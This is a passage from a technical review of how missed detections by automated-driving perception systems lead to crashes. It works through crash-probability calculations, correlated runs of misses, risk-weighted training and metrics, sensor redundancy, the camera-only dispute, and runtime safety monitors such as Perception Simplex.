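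The multiplication also assumes that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than in harmless ones. Suppose it rains 5% of the time, and rain makes the detector miss obstacles ten times as often and doubles the exposure from 0.2 to 0.4. The true collision rate is then 28% higher than the rate calculated by multiplying the average miss rate by the average exposure. Oboril and colleagues allow for such differences by calculating a separate rate for each speed range and type of driving and adding the results, weighted by driving time. This works only with enough data for each combination, and their data were thin. The distribution of speeds in HighD still changed noticeably with each recording they added, and Lyft's recordings are not from motorways.

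### Fourteen misses in front of a stopped car

Salay and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker DENSO, count sequences of misses instead of single frames. Their method, ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), is a linking argument: it connects a safety target for the whole car to test results for one detector. For each dangerous scenario, it multiplies three probabilities:

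crash probability = P(scenario) × P(dangerous run of misses, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both)

The first factor is exposure. Engineers add up the results for all listed scenarios, plus an allowance for unlisted ones. Salay and colleagues suggest basing the list on NHTSA's catalogue of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles. The other 0.6% could be a starting point for the allowance, although the catalogue is based on crashes with human drivers, and an automated car may crash in other ways.

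In their worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h in a small German city, in daylight and clear summer weather. The car runs PointPillars at 10 frames a second. It normally brakes gently, at 2 m/s², starting 34.7 m away so that it stops 4 m short of the vehicle. In an emergency it can brake at 2.9 m/s².

Losing the track is most dangerous partway through the stop. When the stopped vehicle is 19.65 m away, the car has slowed to 29 km/h. If the track disappears at that moment, the software treats the road as empty and, in the worst case, accelerates at 3 m/s². After 0.48 seconds the car is travelling at 34 km/h and has about 15.5 m left. That is almost exactly the distance it needs for an emergency stop, so any longer interruption leads to a crash.

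At 10 frames a second, 0.48 seconds is five frames. The tracker keeps an object through eight missed frames and drops it after the ninth. The detector therefore has to miss the vehicle in at least 9 + 5 = 14 frames to cause a crash. The whole stop takes at most 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. If p is the chance of a miss in each frame and the misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses is

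P = Σ C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

To measure p, Salay and colleagues ran the detector on KITTI frames that had a car ahead. They treated crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 m) separately. Because a small test can understate the miss rate by chance, they used the upper end of each measured rate's 99% confidence interval.

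| Scenes | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Rate used | Probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

The probability of a crash, weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, is 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000 stops. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped vehicle every 500 m. The car travels 1.11 m per frame, so one frame in 450 ends such a scene, an exposure of 0.0022. Multiplying this exposure by the crash probability gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. At 36,000 frames per hour, that is one crash in about 125 hours.

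That would be a very poor record for a car, but the figure is an upper bound based on several deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The calculation uses a stopped vehicle every 500 m, which few roads have, and a car that can brake only about a third as hard as most cars can on a dry road. Salay and colleagues also count any 14 misses among the 55 frames as a crash, but the tracker bridges scattered misses, and even two separate runs of nine would not cause a crash.

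The confidence margins affect the calculated crash rate more than any of this. With the measured miss rates instead of those raised by the margins, the same formula gives one crash in about 21,000 hours. Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the published risk, although the detector missed slightly less often in them than in ordinary scenes. It missed the car ahead in three of only 67 crowded frames, and such a small sample needs a wide margin. Testing a few thousand more crowded frames might greatly reduce the calculated crash rate, even if the detector stayed the same.

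### When one miss follows another

All of these figures assume that misses are independent from one frame to the next. If that were true, the risk would be far smaller than even one crash in 21,000 hours, because a crash requires misses more or less in a row. At a miss rate of 5.2%, 14 independent misses in a row would happen about four times in 10¹⁷ stops. Nearly all the real risk must therefore come from misses that aren't independent.

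Salay and colleagues acknowledge this. They consider independence reasonable for typical cars, but if a detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame too. Independence also depends on the cause of the misses. Rain may disturb each frame differently, while paint that reflects laser light badly stays the same throughout the approach.

Suppose the detector misses one stopped vehicle in 100 in every frame in which that vehicle appears. The calculated probability of a crash per stop then rises from 0.0001 to at least 0.01. At 80 stops an hour, the car would crash at least once every hour and a quarter on average. The test on single frames would not reveal this, because a detector that always missed one vehicle in 100 and missed the others in 4.2% of frames would still have an overall miss rate of 5.2%.

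Shorter runs of misses also change the result. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* simulates misses with a two-state Markov chain, in which an object is either detected or undetected and has a fixed chance of switching state in each frame. The table shows the results of using such a chain in the stopped-car example. The detector misses 5.2% of frames in every row, and only the average length of a run of misses changes.

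| Average gap | Probability of a 14-frame gap per stop | Average time between such gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 frames (independent misses) | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁴ hours |
| 2 frames | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 92 hours |
| 3 frames | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 3 hours |
| 5 frames | 2.6 × 10⁻² | 29 minutes |

A 14-frame gap can cause a crash only if it begins near the worst moment. But once the average gap reaches two frames, or 0.2 seconds, the supposedly cautious figure of one in 10,000 stops is too low to include every 14-frame gap. The calculation is far more sensitive to gap length than to any other input.

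Real gaps can be much longer. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* describes a recorded drive in which BEVFusion, a detector that can combine camera and lidar data, missed a vehicle directly ahead for about 16 seconds, or 160 frames at the dataset's 10 frames per second. Avoiding the vehicle would have required braking at no more than 2.4 m/s², so the situation was not extreme. No tracker could have bridged a gap that long, and a model that assumes independent misses would almost never produce one.

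Long gaps in detection are normal because whatever hides an object in one frame usually hides it in the next. Motro and Ghosh's tracker therefore stores, for each object, the probability that the detector can currently find it at all. A safety calculation could include this probability.

To measure it, engineers have to record whole approaches and count how many end with the detector still missing the vehicle. By the rule of three, they need 30,000 approaches with no such case to show that it happens in fewer than one in 10,000. A car that meets 80 stopped vehicles an hour would take 375 hours to record that many. Salay and colleagues tested about 1,500 frames, which is enough to estimate a miss rate per frame but not to measure the rare cases in which the detector never finds a vehicle.

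### The same calculation with a camera

Both worked examples use a lidar detector, but *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applied ISCaP to a camera detector, YOLOv5x6, using driving images from BDD100K. Its safety calculation excludes two groups of images in which the detector was unreliable, one of them dark city streets, and uses a miss rate of 0.23 per frame. With the same exposure of 0.0022, this gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or about one every three minutes.

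This figure is far too high because the study counted every missed frame as a crash. The study did not calculate the chance of 14 misses in 55 frames from the single-frame miss rate, although the same limits apply to its tracker. The table includes this calculation for three possible miss rates, again assuming independent frames and 80 stops an hour.

| Miss rate per frame | Probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | Average time between crashes |
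|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 33,000 hours |
| 10% | 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 15 hours |
| 23% | 0.38 | 2 minutes |

At a 23% miss rate, restoring the step doesn't help. The detector would miss 13 of the 55 frames on average, so 14 misses would be normal, and the formula can no longer separate harmless scattered misses from dangerous runs. The calculation would have to count runs directly. If misses were independent, a run of 14 would occur only about once in 330,000 hours. The two counting methods give intervals of two minutes and 330,000 hours for the same detector, so neither figure is much use without data on how long runs of misses last.

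The 23% is itself doubtful. Another table in the same study implies that the detector missed a car in the driving path in only about 0.5% of all images. The rate must be higher among images that have a car in the path, but if one image in ten did, it would be 5%, much the same as for the lidar detector. Raising the miss rate from 5% to 10% raises the calculated crash rate about 2,000-fold, so an engineer would need to know the camera's miss rate for stopped vehicles much more precisely than this, in each kind of light and weather.

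### Training on the errors that matter

In both models, only some misses add to the collision rate, but standard training penalizes all misses about equally. No detector avoids all errors, so several research groups have tried to shift the errors that remain to places where they do little harm.

In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) begin with the controller, the software that acts on the detector's output. They replace the detector with a simple statistical model of its errors and calculate a risk function ρ(s, ε), which gives the harm likely to follow from each possible error ε in each situation s. The function can represent the average outcome or, for more caution, only the worst outcomes.

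They use the function in two ways. One is to add it to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = usual loss + λ·ρ(s, ε)

where λ sets how much weight the risk receives. The other is to choose more training images from situations where an error makes a large difference. They measure this difference by subtracting the risk without an error from the risk with the worst possible error.

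Their simplest example is a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright using camera images. If the pendulum leans to the right and the software overestimates the lean, the controller still pushes in the correct direction. If the software reports that the pendulum is upright, the controller does nothing and the pendulum falls. The two errors may be equally large, but only the second is dangerous. Similarly, overestimating the distance to an obstacle is worse than underestimating it. With only 50 training images, a standard network kept the pendulum up for 152 time steps on average, while a network trained on images from the risky situations reached the maximum of 500 in every trial.

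The main test used a camera system that helps an aircraft avoid other aircraft. Its detector, a version of YOLOv5, was trained on 10,000 simulated images. When the detector found another aircraft, the controller ordered a climb or descent if necessary. Corso and colleagues simulated 1,000 encounters, all of which would have ended in a near mid-air collision without action. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 100 m of each other horizontally and 50 m vertically at the same time.

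Choosing the training images by risk, which developers can do without redesigning the network, reduced near-collisions by 33% compared with standard training. Changing the loss as well brought the reduction to 37%, while changing the loss alone helped only slightly.

The images that received the most weight showed encounters with just enough time left to avoid a collision. Encounters in which a collision was already inevitable received little weight, because detecting the other aircraft no longer changed the outcome. For a car at 100 km/h on a dry road, the equivalent would be obstacles a little beyond the stopping distance of 62 m. A miss at 150 m does no harm if the detector finds the obstacle soon afterwards. Unlike in the aircraft case, a detection at 40 m is still useful to a car, because late braking reduces the impact speed.

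Two simplifications make the method harder to apply to cars. Corso and colleagues ignored false alarms because they affect only efficiency in the aircraft example, but on a road they can cause rear-end collisions. A car's detector trained this way might learn to report obstacles too readily. The method also assumes that errors depend only on the current situation, so it doesn't cover systems that combine several frames, as nearly every car with a tracker does. The aircraft example used artificial camera images and simulated aircraft that flew in straight lines.

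Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, tried a simpler rule that needs no model of the controller. They changed the way training measures the overlap between a detected box and the real object, so that the parts of the object nearest the car count most. Each point on the object receives the weight

weight = (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

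If α = 4 and a vehicle's near end is 10 m away and its far end is 14 m away, the near end counts almost four times as much as the far end. A network trained this way tends to place boxes slightly too close rather than too far away.

SparseDrive is an image-to-trajectory network that also detects objects. Adding this rule to it reduced the share of planned paths that led to a collision from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. The network's standard detection score also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a developer who chose between the two versions by that score would have picked the one with more collisions. However, the difference is only about three paths in 10,000, and the tests used recorded drives, so the car never followed the planned paths.

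### Do danger-weighted scores predict crashes?

Standard scores can stay high even when a detector misses a dangerous object. *EPSM* (2025) describes a scene in which a detector misses a vehicle approaching an intersection from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout because the detector finds most of the other objects. A score that accounts for the danger falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the vehicle comes closer.

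A planner-centred metric weighs errors by their effect on the car's planned path. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a planning network on more than a million recorded trajectories. Given a list of objects, it predicts how likely the car is to be at each point of a grid over the next four seconds. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, then measure how far the two predictions differ. Their score, PKL, adds up this difference over all time steps:

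PKL = Σ_t Σ_x P_t(x) · ln(P_t(x)/Q_t(x))

P is the prediction with the true objects, Q is the prediction with the detected ones, x is a point on the grid, and t is a moment in the next four seconds. Suppose there are only two possible positions, one for a car that brakes and one for a car that drives on. If the prediction gives a 90% chance of braking with the true objects and 10% with the detected ones, the difference at that moment is 1.76. If the detector misses a parked car that doesn't affect the path, the difference is zero.

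PKL gives more weight to near and fast vehicles, although nobody programmed it to do so. Philion and colleagues also showed people scenes in which PKL and the standard scores ranked detection errors differently. People agreed with PKL's ranking 79% of the time. This is evidence that PKL matches human judgement about danger, but the researchers didn't compare PKL scores with crashes.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, using other scores of the same type. They tested each of 16 lidar detectors in the same simulated car, with the same tracker and planner, on 36 city routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic. They then calculated how closely each detection score matched the number of collisions, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match). The nuScenes Detection Score in the table combines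 average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed.

| Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, near objects weighted more | 0.955 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.903 |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.770 |
| Difference between the paths' end points | 0.653 |

The planner-centred scores predicted collisions worse than plain average precision. One likely reason is that they measure only how far apart the two paths are. If a false alarm makes the planned path 5 m shorter and a missed detection makes another path 5 m longer, both errors get the same score, but the longer path may end in a collision. Averaging over a whole route also gives little weight to the few frames in which a crash is likely. PKL might do better, since it compares probabilities instead of single paths, but Schreier and colleagues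 didn't test it.

Weighting by distance is much cruder than consulting a planner, but it gave the best match. Liao and colleagues also found a large gain from a simple score that checks whether a detected box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. Combined with the nuScenes score, it had a correlation of 0.925 with simulated collisions, compared with 0.806 for the nuScenes score alone and 0.699 for average precision.

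These comparisons favour danger-weighted scores, but they aren't conclusive. Only sixteen detectors were tested, and half were less-trained versions of the others. With a sample this small, a measured correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value between about 0.74 and 0.97, so the distance-weighted score's advantage could be chance. All the cars used one planner, and another planner might react badly to different errors. Weighting by distance also made average precision worse at predicting the overall driving score, which includes how much of the route the car completes. Schreier and colleagues note that this weighting rewards overly defensive cars.

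Calculating such a score takes about four minutes per detector, while the simulated drives took three days on one graphics card, so the scores are useful for choosing between detectors. They don't give a collision rate, though. Because the correlation is 0.95, the detector with the better score will probably crash less often in the simulator, but both detectors could still have severe crashes far more often than once in a million hours.

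*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a system that uses the planner while the car is driving. It adds imaginary objects to the planner's scene to find where a real object would change the car's braking, and it directs the detector there. With this system, two of 465 simulated drives ended in a collision that braking could have prevented, compared with five to eight for four other ways of running the detector. Processing every image at full resolution led to six. The difference between two and six could be due to chance, and the paper presents the experiment as a test of braking behaviour, not of driving safety.

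Most of these scores are also computed separately for each frame, so they leave out the length of gaps, which mattered most in the stopped-car calculation. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* accounts for gap length by scoring a whole run of errors at once. For a missed object, the score is the hardest braking the car would have needed at any point during the miss. Between 65% and 93% of errors on two public datasets fell below the thresholds for danger. The researchers recommend the method for finding the failures most worth studying, but not as a substitute for tests in which the car reacts to its own mistakes.

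## Backing up the cameras with other sensors and monitors

If one detector misses an obstacle, a second one may still find it. Engineers can add another camera, a different kind of sensor, or a program that checks the first detector while the car drives. The benefit depends on how often both fail at the same time and on what the car does when they disagree.

### The arithmetic of a second detector

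Suppose two detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But suppose 1% of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both. Out of a million obstacles, each detector misses 1,000, and both miss 10 of these for the shared reason. They miss about one more by coincidence, for a total of about 11.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general formula:

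P(both miss) ≈ ρ·p + p²

Here p is each detector's chance of a miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. When p is much smaller than ρ, the first term dominates, and adding the second detector reduces misses by a factor of at most 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.01, making both detectors ten times better lowers the chance that both miss from 11 in a million to 1 in a million, whereas the same improvement would lower it a hundredfold if their misses were independent.

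A shared cause of failure can make two detectors miss the same obstacles more often, even if it doesn't make both fail every time. Suppose they miss obstacles only in fog, which makes up 1% of driving, and each misses one in ten obstacles there. Each then misses one in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses in fog are independent, both miss one in 100 obstacles in fog, or 100 in a million over all driving, compared with one in a million if their misses were independent over all driving.

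Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly mistakes were correlated between pairs of small neural networks that sorted handwritten letters and small photographs. Networks trained on the same data had a correlation of 0.71 on letters and about 0.74 on photographs. Training them on separate data lowered the correlations to 0.58 and 0.65. Using a different network design made almost no difference. With a correlation of 0.6, two detectors that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 would both miss about 600 in a million, only 40% fewer than one detector would miss alone. Training the networks to make different mistakes removed the correlation but made each network worse.

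A similar calculation is possible for real street scenes, using the two camera methods that Liao and colleagues tested in *FuzzRisk*, a detector and a search of the depth map. In normal conditions the detector missed 1,279 of 2,459 nearby objects, and the depth-map search also missed 897 of those. If the misses were independent, both methods would have missed about 620 of the same objects, so the correlation is roughly 0.45. This figure is approximate because the counts imply a higher recall for the depth-map method than the paper reports elsewhere. In simulated snow the correlation was close to zero, but both methods performed so much worse that half of the objects were missed by both.

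Measured correlations between different kinds of sensor on real cars are hard to find. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) estimates each sensor's reliability from Waymo recordings by comparing the sensors with one another. The estimates came close to the true values but changed with the method's settings. Proving that a correlation is low also takes a lot of test data. For a target of one joint miss in a million, Gottschalk and colleagues' formula requires about 3 million test cases, as many as a direct test of the pair would need.

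### Causes that different sensors share

The table shows which conditions can affect both sensors of a pair at once.

| Cause | Two cameras | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | yes | no | no |
| Low sun | usually | rarely | no |
| Fog, spray or dust | yes | yes | hardly |
| Another vehicle hides the obstacle | yes | yes | mostly |
| Similar training data | yes | if networks process both | if networks process both |
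| Fault in the shared computer | yes | yes | yes |

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software faults can freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it. At 100 km/h, if one sensor's data arrives 0.2 seconds later than another's, the same stationary box appears in two positions 5.6 m apart, and the tracker may treat it as two objects. Wear and bad weather can also combine to produce errors that look like ordinary clutter, and a test for single faults may miss them.

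To back up a camera, a sensor must reliably detect the same obstacles, as well as share few causes of failure with it. Radar works in fog and darkness, but a wooden box returns only a weak echo, and many systems ignore stationary echoes because bridges and drain covers produce them too. A radar that misses most boxes can't back up the camera for boxes, even if its errors are independent of the camera's. EVKX's *Sensor Fusion*, a technical guide, distinguishes complementary sensors from redundant ones. A redundant sensor has to meet the same requirement after the other one fails.

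### Brake if either reports an obstacle, or only if both do

With two detectors, the car can brake if either reports an obstacle or only if both do. With three, it can follow the majority. Suppose each detector misses 1,000 of every million obstacles and produces a one-second false alarm every 28 hours, as in the earlier braking example. In the shared-cause columns, 1% of the misses and 1% of the false alarms affect all the detectors.

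| Rule | Misses per million, independent | Misses per million, 1% shared | Time between false alarms, independent | Time between false alarms, 1% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1,000 | 1,000 | 28 hours | 28 hours |
| Either of two | 1 | 11 | 14 hours | 14 hours |
| Both of two | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.4 million hours | 2,800 hours |
| Two of three | 3 | 13 | 470,000 hours | 2,800 hours |

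Braking when either of two detectors reports an obstacle nearly eliminates missed detections but doubles the false alarms. Braking only when both report one nearly eliminates false alarms but doubles the missed detections. Requiring two of three detectors to agree keeps both kinds of error low, but most of the remaining errors then come from causes that affect several detectors at once. Berk (2017) analyses majority voting with dependent errors and notes that earlier estimates of how much test driving is needed assumed the errors were independent.

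The right response also depends on whether the sensors agree and, if they don't, whether the one that reported nothing could have detected the obstacle. Suppose a real box lies in the lane once every 500 hours. If the camera and the lidar both report a box, the chance that it is real is about 85%, enough to justify hard braking even in a driver-assistance system. If only the lidar reports one and the camera is working normally, the chance is about one in 18,000, because the camera would almost certainly have detected a real box. But if low sun has blinded the camera, its failure to report a box is no evidence, and the chance rises to about 5%. By the earlier comparison of harms, a driverless car should then brake.

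*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) records whether the camera or the lidar detected each object, then maps how far each sensor can be trusted at each position around the car. The map covers only recall and comes from past recordings, so it can't show whether the sun is blinding the camera now.

A backup sensor can fail to prevent a crash if the software has a bad rule for combining its data with the camera's. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, in simulation. openpilot gave priority to the camera and ignored any vehicle ahead if the camera's confidence was below 50%. In one run, the radar had the correct position of the car ahead, but the program discarded it and hit the car, a crash it would have avoided with the radar data. In another run, the camera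 overestimated the distance, and the program picked the radar echo of a vehicle in the next lane because it matched the camera's wrong value.

### The dispute over camera-only cars

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued on X in August 2025 that radar and lidar make cars less safe because the software can't determine which readings are correct when theirs conflict with the cameras'. Tesla also argues that people drive by sight, and that a network trained on enough video can do the same.

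Tesla has some evidence for relying on cameras alone. In a 2021 conference talk, Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, showed a drive in which the radar repeatedly lost track of a hard-braking car ahead and another in which an echo from a bridge made the car slow down. In 2022 the camera-only Model Y scored 98% for safety assistance in tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. In July 2025 the Chinese car-review platform Dongchedi and state television put more than 30 cars through staged motorway hazards. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X passed five of the six situations, the best result, although many of the other cars had lidar. The cars also differed in software and braking, so the test shows only that lidar doesn't guarantee a better system.

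Waymo, Mobileye and most Chinese carmakers want sensors that fail for different reasons. Huawei, Nio and Xiaomi use lidar in their more advanced driver-assistance systems, while Xpeng dropped it in 2024 but kept radar. *Why do modern cars need so many different sensors?* (2026), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, illustrates the need with a low winter sun reflecting off a wet road as a car ahead brakes. According to EVKX, Mobileye goes further by separating a camera subsystem from one that uses radar and lidar. If each subsystem failed dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. If the failures had a correlation of 0.01, both would fail in the same hour about once in a million hours, a hundred times less often than one subsystem alone.

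Waymo has the strongest crash record of any driverless company. Its data for 127 million driverless miles through September 2025 show about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas. NHTSA, by contrast, is examining crashes in glare, fog and dust (EA26002) of a kind that radar might have prevented.

When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, so a second sensor can expose camera errors that a camera-only car would make without any sign of them. Musk is right that a second sensor creates disagreements, and that a car that brakes for either sensor brakes unnecessarily more often. More training data can lower a camera's miss rate but can't restore contrast that fog has removed. A camera-only car could still be safe in fog by slowing down, if it recognises in time how little it can see.

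Crash data can't yet settle the dispute. In late 2025 Tesla reported about 5 million miles between major collisions with its supervised system on, compared with about 700,000 for the average US driver. But an attentive driver prevents many of the system's crashes, and the national average includes older cars and different roads. Waymo's cars have no supervising driver, and the company's crash figures use a closer human comparison, but they measure the whole system, including its maps and its choice of cities. US rules require companies to report even minor crashes of driverless cars, but only more serious crashes of cars using driver assistance.

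Tesla's one million miles without a safety monitor are too few to measure its rate of severe crashes. Even with no severe crash in that distance, the true rate could be as high as three per million miles, while human drivers on German motorways have about one per 8 million miles. Showing reliably that one fleet has 20% fewer severe crashes than another would take roughly 300 such crashes in each fleet, or about 2.5 billion miles each at the human rate. Even that would not isolate the effect of the sensors, because the companies differ in other ways. A fairer test would run the same software on the same recorded drives with and without lidar or radar, and count the dangerous failures to detect an obstacle.

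### Perception Simplex

In a Simplex design, a complex program does the driving and a simpler one takes over when the first does something unsafe. Engineers can analyse the simpler program's behaviour mathematically. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied this design to missed obstacles, in response to fatal crashes in which automated systems had not detected a lorry, a trailer or a road barrier.

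The main system was Apollo 5.0, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. A separate safety program uses the lidar data to check only whether there is an obstacle, not what type it is. In each vertical column of laser points, it starts at the road and calculates the slope from one point to the next. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it marks an obstacle. It then checks whether the main detector has reported something in the same place. If not, it calculates where the obstacle could move in the time the car needs to stop. If the car's path overlaps that area, the program applies the brakes and releases them once the main detector reports the obstacle.

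Because the method uses only geometry, Bansal and colleagues could calculate what it is able to detect. An obstacle at distance x is certain to stand out from the road if its height is at least a·x + b, where a and b depend on the lidar. For the lidar on Waymo's recorded cars, an object half a metre high is tall enough at any distance up to 75 m, so this would include the wooden box at 62 m. The safe speed follows from the distance D at which detection is certain:

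v_safe = √((a_brake·L)² + 2·a_brake·D) − a_brake·L

where a_brake is the deceleration and L the delay. This is the stopping-distance formula solved for speed. The simulated car had a coarser lidar that was certain to detect the back of a saloon car only within about 21 m. With braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the safe speed was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). That delay is optimistic, since the safety program alone took up to 0.05 seconds and real brakes need time to build pressure. With a half-second delay, the safe speed falls to 52 km/h.

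The researchers tested the detection method on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public data. Of 7,565 labelled objects that posed a collision risk, it found 7,402 by the automatic criteria. They inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to labels larger than the actual object and 10 to one vehicle that the program had split in two, which left no missed obstacles. By the rule of three, that puts the miss rate below about one in 2,500, but the evidence is weaker than this because many of the 7,565 were the same objects in successive frames.

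They also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s from 10 to 100 m away. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the main detector's output. Below 17.7 m/s, the car with the safety program did as well as one that braked from the start. Above that speed, it had more collisions.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It also assumes that the obstacle has a solid surface that reflects the laser, and that the lidar and brakes work. Fog shortens D, which lowers the safe speed. Under Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, the range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. That is probably too pessimistic, because beam spreading limits a lidar's range in clear air more than absorption does. A stereo version would be harder to guarantee, because matching depends on the obstacle's texture as well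 as its height.

The program also doesn't correct wrong decisions about obstacles that the main system has already detected. It probably wouldn't have braked in Tempe, where Uber's software was tracking the woman but mispredicted her path.

Because the car brakes if either program finds a dangerous obstacle, a false alarm from either one can make it brake unnecessarily. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested this with an obstacle in the neighbouring lane, close to the car's own. The original design braked to a stop in nine of ten runs. Their new version uses the neural network's estimate of the lane markings, brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane and releases the accelerator for those in the next lane. It finished seven of ten runs. Neither version had a collision, even when the neural network missed an obstacle directly ahead. With the neural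 network alone, the car hit that obstacle every time.

The researchers prove that the new version keeps the original guarantee if lane detection is correct and doesn't depend on obstacle detection. But in their test, one neural network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same sensor data, so a single fault could affect both. They also tried sending the missed obstacle's position back to the planner so that the car could steer around it instead of stopping. With this change, the car finished 29 of 39 runs in a separate simulation.

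### Monitors that use only cameras

A monitor can also work without lidar. *FuzzRisk* estimates a distance for every pixel of the camera image, subtracts the average view of the road, and looks for sharp edges in what remains, treating each closed outline as a nearby object. It then measures how well these outlines overlap with the detector's and whether the detector places the object further away. Fuzzy rules, which use degrees such as "low" and "high" instead of fixed limits, combine the two measurements into a risk between 0 and 1. Liao and colleagues tuned the rules to match a score that had predicted collisions well in simulation.

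The depth-map method found 382 of the 1,279 objects that the detector had missed in normal scenes, or 30%. It found 35% of the missed objects in simulated snow and 47% in images with added noise. Slowing the simulated car when the risk passed 0.5 prevented more than 80% of collisions in a valet-parking task, where one of the obstacles was a cow that the detector didn't recognise. However, parking speeds leave much more time to react than motorway speeds do.

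The paper gives no false-alarm rate, so the 80% may have come with frequent unnecessary slowing. The risk is also an average over all nearby objects in the frame, so one missed pedestrian among nine correctly detected cars changes it by only about a tenth and may not slow the car.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* describes a monitor that learns the conditions in which a detector tends to fail, rather than looking for objects itself. It uses the weather, road type, time of day, and the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the image. From 6,127 driving images, it formed ten groups of similar conditions, including the two unreliable ones that the study left out of its safety calculation. If the monitor gives a warning, the car could ask the driver to take over. Engineers can also read the monitor's rules directly, which helps them decide where to allow the system.

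The researchers tested the fuzzy monitor on images from the conditions that their rules allowed. It gave no warning on any of the roughly 11 images that contained a dangerous miss, and it gave false warnings on 3.2% of images, or nearly two minutes in every hour of driving. The abstract nevertheless reports a larger safety gain than other monitors achieved. A neural network trained for the same task caught about 85% of the dangerous misses but raised false warnings on 77% of images. With so few dangerous cases, the fuzzy monitor's true success rate could be as high as 24%. Still, general conditions are probably too crude a signal because, as *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* points out, they can't explain why a camera finds one pedestrian in the rain and misses the next.

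### Warning only when the error matters

A monitor that reacted to every harmless perception error would stop the car constantly. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a way to sort out the dangerous ones. Suppose the radar reports a vehicle that the camera has missed. The software builds a second version of the scene that includes the vehicle, then simulates 1,000 possible futures for each version with the car's planned path unchanged. It calculates

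R = P(B > θ, given A ≤ θ)

where A is the risk in the scene as the car perceived it, B the risk in the alternative scene, and θ a limit that the perceived risk exceeds only 1% of the time. If R is almost certainly above 0.9, the error has made a dangerous scene look safe, and the software can trigger a safety manoeuvre. Because θ adapts to the scene, heavy traffic alone doesn't set off the alarm.

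The researchers tested this on 100 simulated scenarios with deliberate errors, such as missed vehicles, false detections and wrong speeds. The software warned of 22 of the 24 collisions and raised five false alarms in the 76 harmless scenarios. A more cautious method, which assumes that every road user might steer towards the car, caught 23 collisions but raised 71 false alarms.

The warnings came 4.7 seconds before the collision on average, but half came less than about three seconds before it. A car can stop from 100 km/h in three seconds on a dry road, but not on a wet one. The calculation took 0.29 seconds on a desktop computer, during which a car at 100 km/h would travel 8 m.

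These results assume that another program has already detected the error and identified its type. The researchers also created the alternative scenes by adding small random errors to the true positions, so the scenes given to the software were already close to the correct one. At the best-performing setting, the published error bound rules nothing out, because with 1,000 samples it adds 3.9 percentage points to the 99% limit, which takes it above 100%.

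Dangerous errors would also be much rarer on the road than the 24 in 100 in the test. If one error in 1,000 led to a collision, the same success rates would produce about 70 false alarms for each correct warning. A full emergency stop each time would be unacceptable, but a brief, gentle slowdown might be acceptable. The researchers suggest several alarm levels with different responses, so the car could brake hard only in the clearest cases.

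## How safety is argued, tested and regulated

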